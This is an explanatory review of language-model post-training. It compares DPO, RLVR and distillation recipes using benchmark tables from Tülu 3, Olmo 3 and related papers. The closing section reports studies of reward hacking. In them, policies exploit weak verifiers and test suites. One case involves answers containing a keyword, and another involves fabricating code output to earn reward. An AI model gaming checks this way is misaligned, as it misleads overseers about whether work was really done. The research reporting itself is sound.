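A general assistant has to do maths and also hold a conversation, so Lanchantin and colleagues tested online DPO on both, with Math-Verify labelling the maths pairs and Athene-RM-8B the chat pairs. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks:

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
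| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's MATH500 score by 12 points, and chat training after maths training erased the entire maths gain. Training on a mix of the two kept nearly all of the maths gain and did slightly better at chat than chat training alone. DPO makes mixing easy because a pair has the same format whether a program or a reward model labelled it, so nobody has to put 0/1 verdicts and reward scores on a common scale.

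Training on maths after chat also raised the chat scores, from 62.8 to 71.9 on AlpacaEval. The team guesses that this is because the chat benchmarks contain some maths and programming questions. The run that trained on maths before chat scored 78.8, but it had up to 100,000 chat prompts, while the chat-only run had 1,000. The extra data may explain that score better than the maths training does.

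Judging by these results, a developer who must train in stages would do better to put the checked problems last. But the results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the team lacked the computing resources to repeat the mixed runs with GRPO.

### Offline pairs for larger models

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, report more encouraging results for offline DPO, at least for large models. They trained models to judge programs rather than write them. Each prompt contains a programming problem and two to five candidate solutions, exactly one of which passes all the tests. The model reasons about the candidates and names the best. A rule can check that choice because the team had already run the programs.

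The study compared offline DPO with online GRPO for the same number of updates, starting from versions of Qwen 2.5 that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Guessing would score 32%.

| Parameters | GRPO's lead over DPO | DPO's cost per step | GRPO's cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23.27 points | $5.95 | $7.81 |
| 14 billion | 6.65 points | $7.09 | $36.99 |

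With larger models, DPO trailed GRPO by less, and its cost advantage grew from almost nothing to a factor of five, even including the cost of creating the pairs. On the hardest comparisons, where the wrong programs passed at least 70% of the tests, the 14-billion-parameter model scored about the same with DPO (67.6%) as with GRPO (66.8%).

The gap is large for the small model mainly because the 1.5-billion-parameter DPO model gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time, and the scoring counted everything else as wrong. It scored about 21% overall, so it was right in roughly half of the cases where it gave a readable verdict, though these may have been the easier ones. GRPO's reward included a penalty of −1 for breaking the required format, and the policy could learn from its own failures to finish.

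The experiment has no online DPO run, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from that of fresh samples. It does include RAFT, an online method that imitates only correct answers. At 14 billion parameters, RAFT was roughly 12 or 13 points behind GRPO, about twice as far behind as offline DPO was. For a model of that size, learning from wrong answers seems to have helped more than sampling fresh answers.

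Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tried semi-online GRPO, which generates a large batch of answers and makes several updates before generating more. With the largest model, it scored only about 1.4 points above offline DPO and cost 4.4 times as much. They think this contradicts Meta's finding that semi-online training is as good as online training, and they attribute the difference to Meta's use of a model without long reasoning and an older GRPO recipe. But Meta's semi-online runs used DPO rather than GRPO, so both findings would hold if training on slightly old answers harms DPO less.

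### Answers that pass some of the checks

So far, each answer has been either right or wrong, but a program usually has to pass several tests. Suppose a problem has three tests. Program A passes the first two, program B passes only the third, and program C passes only the first. If the reward requires passing every test, all three programs get 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from them. If the reward is the share of tests passed, GRPO trains the model towards A rather than B, even though B passes a test that A fails.

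*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious rule, under which one answer beats another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. Here A beats C, and B remains unranked. This gives DPO a pair to train on even though no program is correct.

They applied the DPO loss to all such pairs, sampling eight fresh answers per prompt for each update, and compared it with GRPO. They also introduced their own method, POLPO, which starts from the same comparisons and the same implicit rewards. POLPO maximises the probability that all the comparisons in a group hold at once, where DPO treats each pair separately. For a single comparison, the two are identical. The figures below are the percentages of answers that passed every check, and on MathIF the answer to the maths problem also had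 to be right:

| Benchmark | GRPO, all checks or nothing | GRPO, share of checks passed | Online DPO | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (code), 0.6B model | 41.5 | 42.5 | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| MBPP (code), 4B model | 66.5 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| APPS Introductory (code) | 23.6 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 25.9 |
| IFM5 (instructions) | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF (instructions) | 88.3 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
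| MathIF (instructions and maths) | 22.6 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 33.8 |

Online DPO scored lower than GRPO on code. With the 4-billion-parameter model, however, the difference was well within the variation between runs, and the APPS figures come from one run each. On IFM5, where a prompt has up to five constraints, such as a required format, DPO scored about four points higher, a large difference compared with the variation over three runs.

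POLPO used the same comparisons as DPO and came first on all three code tests, which suggests that the pairs themselves did not cause DPO's weakness on code. Using these comparisons to set GRPO's advantages worked less well, and that version scored slightly below ordinary GRPO on MBPP with both models. Yamashita and colleagues also found that, when training on code, computing POLPO's loss in place of GRPO's took less than 0.1% more time.

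## Direct preference optimisation followed by rule-rewarded reinforcement learning

A developer can run DPO first, on prompts where only a person or a model can judge which answer is better, and then use reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards on problems a program can check. Few requests to an assistant are of the second kind, so rules alone would leave much of its behaviour untrained.

Running DPO first may also help the reinforcement learning, because problems that the policy never solves provide no training signal in RLVR. If DPO raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight answers with at least one correct answer rises from 8% to 34%. The Allen Institute for AI has tested whether reinforcement learning does as well without DPO in two of its recipes, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

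### How Tülu 3 made its preference pairs

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied SFT, then DPO, then RLVR to Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They made most of their preference pairs with an updated version of the UltraFeedback procedure, with newer models in the pool that wrote the four answers to each prompt. For some prompts, the Tülu SFT model wrote one of the answers. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. As in Zephyr's data, the rejected answer was picked at random from those with lower ratings.

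The 8B model trained on about 271,000 pairs. Adding new prompts helped more than adding pairs for existing prompts. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without new prompts brought no gain on average. The choice of judge had little effect, with the average score falling from 57.3 to 56.6 when Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o.

The team used a different method to make nearly 20,000 pairs for teaching the model to obey stated constraints. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one constraint, for example by dropping a requirement for exactly three paragraphs. An answer to the relaxed prompt then served as the rejected answer to the original. These pairs clearly raised scores on IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. Synthetic preference data for maths and coding did not improve scores in those areas, which is one argument for training those skills on checked answers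 instead.

Lambert and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens:

−log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − (β/|y_r|) · log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) )

Because these per-token averages are small, the team set β to 5 rather than the usual 0.1. In an early comparison, the length-normalised loss was the only one that improved on the SFT model, averaging 57.3 against 55.7. Standard DPO scored 55.2. But the team tried six settings of the length-normalised loss, with results from 46.8 to 57.3, and only one of standard DPO.

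### The verifiers and the PPO run

The RLVR stage used about 30,000 prompts from three sources:

- 7,473 school maths problems from GSM8K. A program takes the last number in the answer and compares it with the key.
- 7,500 competition problems from MATH. The program looks for the final answer in three different formats, because models often ignored the one they had been shown. In evaluation, this flexibility sometimes raised a model's score by as much as 10 points.
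- 14,973 instructions with an added constraint. Each type of constraint has its own checking function.

Tülu 3 trained the policy with PPO, giving a reward of 10 for a correct answer and a penalty of 10 for an answer that reached the length limit before finishing. The value network started as a copy of a general reward model, which worked better than starting it from the DPO model. Tülu 3 therefore still needed a learned reward model, although it didn't use that model's scores in the reward. When the team tried adding those scores to the verifier's reward, average results became noisier, and GSM8K scores were better without them.

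On 8 GPUs, the reinforcement learning run for the 8B model took 65 hours and DPO took 10. The team evaluated the model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval, so its scores on those two benchmarks are probably a little too high.

### What each stage added

These are the scores after SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The averages cover 12 benchmarks for the two smaller models and 10 for the largest.

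| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
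| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

DPO accounts for most of the improvement, even on the maths problems that rules can check. For the 8B model, DPO added 4.1 points to the average score and RLVR added 0.4. For the 70B model, RLVR produced no visible gain in the average.

The largest model fits the idea of complementary stages better. DPO lowered its MATH score by 3.5 points, and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. For RLVR, the team used only the MATH problems, because the model had little left to gain on GSM8K and the constraint data had not helped much in early runs. The MATH score rose by more than 5 points within 25 steps and had not levelled off by step 75, when the team stopped the run for lack of computing power.

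DPO's large gain on MATH for the 8B model may be partly due to format. The team also had a second set of benchmarks, whose results they did not look at during development. On one of these, DeepMind Mathematics, DPO raised the 8B model's score by only 0.7 points, from 32.3 to 33.0, and RLVR then added 2.4 points. Lambert and colleagues think training made their models too prone to write mathematics in LaTeX, as MATH often requires, and that this interfered with reasoning and answer extraction on DeepMind Mathematics.

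Safety doesn't fit the division of labour between DPO and RLVR. DPO made all three models less safe by these tests, even though a judge has to decide whether a refusal is appropriate. On one collection of jailbreak prompts, the 8B model scored 88.3% after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR.

### Signs of over-optimisation in Tülu 3

Training too hard on one target is still a risk when a fixed rule computes the reward. Some runs with the 8B model reached 89.4% on GSM8K and 84.8% on IFEval, both higher than the released model's scores, but these runs tended to do worse on other benchmarks.

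The models had also learned the particular constraints in IFEval better than the general skill of following constraints. The team wrote 52 new constraints, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, and the final 8B model satisfied them only 24.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% on IFEval. The new constraints may simply be harder, but RLVR added just 0.4 points on them. Other developers' models showed a similar gap.

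Lambert and colleagues also ran RLVR on GSM8K directly from an SFT model. This run reached the same reward on the training problems as one that started from a DPO model, but the model moved further from its starting point to do so, and its test scores were usually lower. This is modest evidence that the DPO stage helps, since it comes from one benchmark and a development version of the model.

The institute kept the same order for its next models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that RLVR produced the final versions, with GRPO replacing PPO for the 1B and 32B models. After the first pass of RLVR, the 13B model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version.

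### Delta learning

Tülu 3 relied on strong models to write good chosen answers and on GPT-4o to judge them. Later work from the same institute suggests that neither is necessary. Delta learning is the idea that a model learns more from the difference between the two answers in a preference pair than from the quality of either one.

Suppose a policy makes an arithmetic error in 15% of its solutions. The chosen answers come from a model that makes one 20% of the time, and the rejected answers from a model that makes one 50% of the time. Imitating the chosen answers would raise the policy's error rate towards 20%. DPO trains on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, so it makes these errors less likely, because they are much more common in the rejected answers. The effects of habits that both models share roughly cancel out.

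*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this on the Tülu 3 8B SFT model. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers, the policy scored 0.4 points higher on average than one trained on Tülu 3's own preference data. Chosen answers from Llama 3.2 3B raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points, although Llama 3.2 3B was worse at GSM8K than the policy being trained.

### Why Olmo 3 used DPO on reasoning traces

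Developers of most open reasoning models had skipped preference training because they saw it as a way to fit a model to people's tastes. *Olmo 3* used it to improve reasoning, after training its 7B model to imitate more examples had stopped helping. The model had already been trained on over two million examples, many of them long reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before answering.

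For each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen trace came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. No judge or verifier compared the two traces, and the label depended only on which model wrote them, so it must be wrong for some pairs. One reason for this shortcut was that too few open models produced reasoning traces to fill a pool like the one used for Tülu 3.

The team then compared two uses of the same data, starting from a development version of the 7B model:

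| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen traces | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen traces lowered its score on all ten benchmarks. The team suspects that these traces were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. Training it to prefer the chosen traces to bad ones raised its average score by 2.6 points, with the largest gains in maths, coding (LiveCodeBench) and logic.

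A performance gap between the two models that generate the preference data does not guarantee that DPO will improve the policy. Qwen3 32B scores 25 points higher than Qwen3 0.6B on IFEval, but DPO on their traces lowered the policy's IFEval score by 4.5 points. When the team worked on a second model, adding more coding prompts to the preference data lowered coding scores.

### Reinforcement learning with and without the DPO stage

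*Olmo 3* contains the most direct test of whether the DPO stage earns its place. The team ran RLVR for 1,000 steps from the 7B SFT model and from the same model after DPO:

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
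| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval (constraints) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| **Average** | **70.1** | **72.7** | **71.9** | **74.1** |

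Using both stages gave the best average score, 2.2 points above RLVR alone and 1.4 above DPO alone. DPO alone did slightly better than RLVR alone and used a small fraction of the compute. The full RLVR run for this model originally took about 15 days, and still took 6 after the team rewrote its software.

In this table, RLVR added 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model. *Olmo 3* describes reinforcement learning as giving greater improvements after DPO than straight after SFT, which is true of the final scores but not of these gains. DPO seems to have given the policy a head start, most of which it kept, without increasing the gain from reinforcement learning itself.

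Based on the team's measurements of how much each benchmark varies when repeated, evaluation noise should move the average by only about 0.2 points, much less than the 2.2-point lead. GPQA, the noisiest of the ten benchmarks, contributes an unusually large share of that lead, but the lead is still 1.6 points without it. A more serious limitation is that the team did only one training run per condition, so nobody knows how much a second run would have differed.

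The comparison also gives the DPO policy more training, because it saw 200,000 extra prompts with answers from Qwen models before both policies had the same number of RLVR steps. A fairer comparison would give the other policy extra reinforcement learning that used as much compute as the DPO stage, though DPO uses so little that this wouldn't add many steps. It is less clear whether the advantage from DPO would last through a much longer run.

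In the training curves, the DPO policy stayed ahead of the SFT policy on AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning did little to improve scores. On the maths benchmark Omega, whose training problems were in the RLVR mix, both policies finished at about the same level. On AIME 2025, the SFT policy nearly caught up. The case for DPO is therefore strongest for skills that the later rewards don't cover. For skills that RLVR targets directly, a long enough run might make the DPO stage redundant.

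DPO also raised pass@k on AIME at every k up to 32, even though it lowered the entropy of the policy's output. If RLVR mainly turns occasional successes into reliable ones, as Yue and colleagues argued, a higher pass@k is useful in a starting model.

### A longer run undoes part of the DPO stage

The 32B reasoning model went through the same stages. After releasing it, the team continued the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 and called the result Olmo 3.1:

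| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 750 steps | RLVR, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved chat but hurt constraint-following, and the reinforcement learning that followed had the opposite effects. By step 2,300 of reinforcement learning, the AlpacaEval score had fallen to exactly where it was before DPO. The two stages train different things here, but the later stage can erase the earlier one's gains.

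This happened even though not all the rewards were computed by rules. About a fifth of the prompts in the 7B model's RLVR data, which the 32B run reused, were general requests scored by a language model, included to stop the policy from specialising too far. In a test on a 7B model, training on constraints alone raised IFEval but lowered AlpacaEval, and the mixture largely avoided this trade-off. A fifth was evidently not enough to keep the 32B model's AlpacaEval score from falling over a longer run. Lanchantin and colleagues had seen the opposite problem, in which chat training after maths training wiped out the maths gain.

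### Choosing pairs with the next stage in mind

Olmo 3 also has a version that answers without a long reasoning trace. For this model, the team first updated Tülu 3's procedure with better models and a better judge. The new pairs gave an average score of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old ones, apparently because all the models in the pool now wrote good answers, so the pairs contained little contrast. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B gave 57.6, and combining both sets of pairs gave 60.4.

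Larger models write longer answers, so training on these pairs also makes a policy long-winded. The team therefore removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered scores on maths benchmarks, where longer answers help, but made the model more pleasant to use.

After reinforcement learning, the policy trained on the filtered pairs also scored higher on benchmarks. Its scores rose more steadily, while runs from the wordier DPO model showed signs of instability earlier. The team guesses that a concise policy makes better use of a fixed limit on answer length, which was 8,000 tokens for the 7B model. This gives developers a good reason not to pick the DPO checkpoint with the highest score, since a different one may be the best starting point for RLVR.

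### How published recipes have changed

Lambert and Timbers and Lambert's lecture on DPO outline the main training stages of many open models. Arranged by date, they show DPO spreading and then dropping out of several of the most prominent recipes:

| Model | Date | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
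| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | SFT, then DPO on reasoning traces |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO on semi-online data, then RLVR |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | An offline preference stage that combines DPO with a second loss |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | SFT, specialist teachers, distillation into one model |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, agentic tasks and general tasks |
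| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists, distillation into one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers |

For Llama 3, Meta used rejection sampling, in which it sampled several answers to each prompt from the policy and selected the best for SFT with a reward model. It then ran DPO on preference pairs. Meta used the reward model only to filter answers and did no online reinforcement learning. Hugging Face also did no reinforcement learning after DPO for SmolLM3. Liquid AI's training of LFM2 is closer to that of Tülu 3. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA scored the preference data with a reward model that generates a written judgement.

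The 2026 recipes respond to a problem with reinforcement learning on many skills at once. According to Lambert and Timbers, training maths, coding and agentic tasks in one run eventually improves some at the expense of others. Training separate specialist models avoids this and lets teams work in parallel. DeepSeek used an intermediate version of this approach for V3.2, released in December 2025. It trained six specialists with reinforcement learning, used SFT to teach their answers to one model, and then trained that model on all the tasks together with GRPO.

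Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash replaced this with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes teachers that each train on rewards for their own domain. A single student then writes its own answers, and the teacher for that domain corrects them token by token. In the simplest form, the signal for each token is

log( π_teacher(token) / π_student(token) )

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the signal is −1.6 and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the signal is +1.1. The signal's average over the student's answers, with its sign reversed, is the KL divergence that RLHF uses as a penalty, with a teacher in place of the reference model.

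Unlike offline DPO, this kind of distillation uses fresh samples and provides a correction for every token. *MOPD* (2026), the paper on the method, reports that the student matched or beat the relevant teacher on most benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 goes further by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

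The method is spreading beyond general-purpose models. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) describes a model for semiconductor engineering that learns from four specialists. Its post-training consists of SFT and distillation, with no DPO stage. Some large developers instead rely on SFT and reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, both from 2026.

Apertus 1.5 still uses DPO, and specialist models can go through preference training before they become teachers. Lambert and Timbers describe MiMo's teachers as products of older-style recipes. An outline of the main stages might not mention DPO even if it was used.

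### Where DPO may still pay

Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, suggests that DPO helps most in recipes like Olmo's, where training data from many teachers leaves the model with inconsistent behaviour. He expects it to help less after cleaner training. He offers this as a hypothesis, and the Olmo 3 results can't settle it. Settling it would require the same four-way comparison on a model whose SFT data came from a single source.

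*MOPD* offers some indirect support. Distillation went smoothly when the teachers had been trained from the same model as the student, but with outside teachers it became progressively unstable, and one run collapsed after about 18 steps. DPO works much better with outside models, as Olmo's use of Qwen's answers shows. A developer without strong specialist models of its own may therefore still find it easier to learn from someone else's models through preference pairs.

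Lambert's view that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one is harder to assess, because the companies with the best models don't publish the evidence. Lambert and Timbers say only that closed recipes in 2024 used many stages of RLHF. Outsiders generally can't tell which preference loss, if any, a closed laboratory uses, what data it trains on, or whether it has tested its recipe with a stage left out. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that post-training data had not been released for any of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

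Downloadable weights don't solve this problem. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) looked for open models with public data from every stage of training and found only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The best evidence for putting DPO before RLVR therefore comes from the one institute that publishes enough for others to check it.

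## When a rule is accurate enough to serve as a reward

In most of the recipes above, reinforcement learning on checked answers comes late and can run for thousands of steps, so a policy has many chances to learn from the verifier's mistakes. The harm depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to cause these mistakes, and less on how often the verifier makes them.

### Two error rates and one signal

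Let f₊ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and f₋ the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, a right answer earns 1 − f₋ on average and a wrong one earns f₊. The difference between them is

J = (1 − f₋) − f₊ = 1 − f₊ − f₋

A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones gives right answers an average reward of 0.80 and wrong answers an average of 0.05. The difference, which statisticians call Youden's index (J), is 0.75.

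Take the earlier group in which 3 of 8 answers are correct. The average reward is now about 0.33, and subtracting it leaves +0.47 for a right answer and −0.28 for a wrong one. A perfect verifier would give +0.625 and −0.375, so the errors have shrunk both advantages to 75% of their proper size without changing their direction. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the factor about 0.77 here.)

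At J = 0, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, as a coin flip would, so the reward provides no signal on average. Below 0, it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. A verifier can be highly accurate and still have a J of 0. For example, one that accepts every answer is 90% accurate when 90% of the answers are right.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for a whole GRPO run. Let p be the policy's probability of answering a problem wrongly. In the simplest version of their model, p changes at the rate

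−η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the verifier is, and the noise only costs time. If J is negative, p rises towards 1. The result assumes random errors, no KL penalty, and a policy that is sometimes right.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the test programs. These scores are averages over five runs after 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

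| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. But none of the noisy runs had matched the clean run by the end of training, so the experiment doesn't show that noise merely slows learning.

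The two rows at J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues' analysis of late training predicts the opposite, that mistakes disappear faster when the verifier never rejects a right answer, although they say the result supports their analysis. Their equation fits the result early in training. When 87% of answers are wrong, σ is about 0.19 for the verifier that only rejects too much and 0.44 for the one that only accepts too much, so the policy should learn more than twice as fast from the stricter verifier.

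With a KL penalty, random verifier errors can permanently lower the success rate instead of only delaying learning. The errors reduce the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, so the best policy multiplies the starting odds of success by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the starting success rate is 37.5%, the best policy succeeds 82% of the time with a perfect verifier and 73% with J = 0.75.

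### How real verifiers err

Rules that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measured their recall, the share of correct answers they accept. Gupta and Joshi report recall of 0.86 to 0.93 in maths and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions, where answers take less predictable forms. In maths, at least 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct.

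Many of the rejections come from how developers configure the verifier. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection had to be a mistake. Four widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of one library gave different results on about half of them. In one default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers that the software was supposed to handle. One verifier also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

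Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of the 226,000 maths responses rejected by one popular rule were correct. They counted a response as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and their manual check of 200 such responses found one error. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and notation.

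That 38.5% is the share of the verifier's rejections that were mistakes, not its false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers it rejects. Suppose a policy gets 90 of 100 problems right, and the verifier rejects 6 of those answers along with the 10 wrong ones. Then 37.5% of its rejections are mistakes, but its false-negative rate is only 6.7%.

Test suites for programs usually err in the other direction, by accepting wrong solutions. Expanding the tests for HumanEval 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 19 to 29%, according to Gupta and Joshi. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a program that made repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. The same paper describes another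 audit, TestJack, in which extra tests refuted 34.4% of 4,487 solutions that had passed on five benchmarks.

A language model can compare answers more flexibly than a rule, but it tends to accept too many wrong ones. On MATH-500, one rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, which is one minus the sum of these two error rates, was about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model.

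Even a formal proof checker such as Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended.

### Why the kind of error matters more than its rate

Some policies learn well from very noisy verdicts. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 maths problems and reversed every verdict on a random 40% of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Training failed when verdicts were reversed on 50% of the problems.

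The average J at 40% is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, so the theory correctly predicts learning. It wrongly predicts learning for Llama-3.1-8B at 30%, where the average J is 0.4 but accuracy dropped to zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports no steady fall in the same Llama model's peak score when it was trained under noise. However, that study ran each noisy setting only once and used programming problems, so it doesn't establish how fragile the model is.

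The Qwen result may also be weaker evidence about noisy verifiers than it seems. Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that ignored the answer and gave credit for phrases such as "first, I need to". The model reached 70.2% on MATH-500 before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room to answer. That is within six points of its score with a perfect reward, so MATH-500 is a poor test of how much this model learned from correct verdicts.

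Wrong answer keys do more damage when they match the policy's own mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong answers that a model had produced. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, by up to 11.4%. When every key was one of these wrong answers, training worked less well than rewarding the right format alone, and the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model when each had several tries.

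Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, provide the clearest comparison between random errors and errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Their models had to add and subtract decimals, so a program could always compute the true answer. They then planted one kind of error at a time in the verifier. These are the percentages of problems solved in one try after 500 steps:

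| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

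Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% at the same sampling temperature.

The keywords "Certainly" and "python" both earn the full reward, but the policy learns a different behaviour from each. It can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer contains the word and earns 1, the advantages vanish and learning stops. To include "python", the policy starts writing code. It can't run the code, so it makes up the output, and training reinforces this until the model can hardly add.

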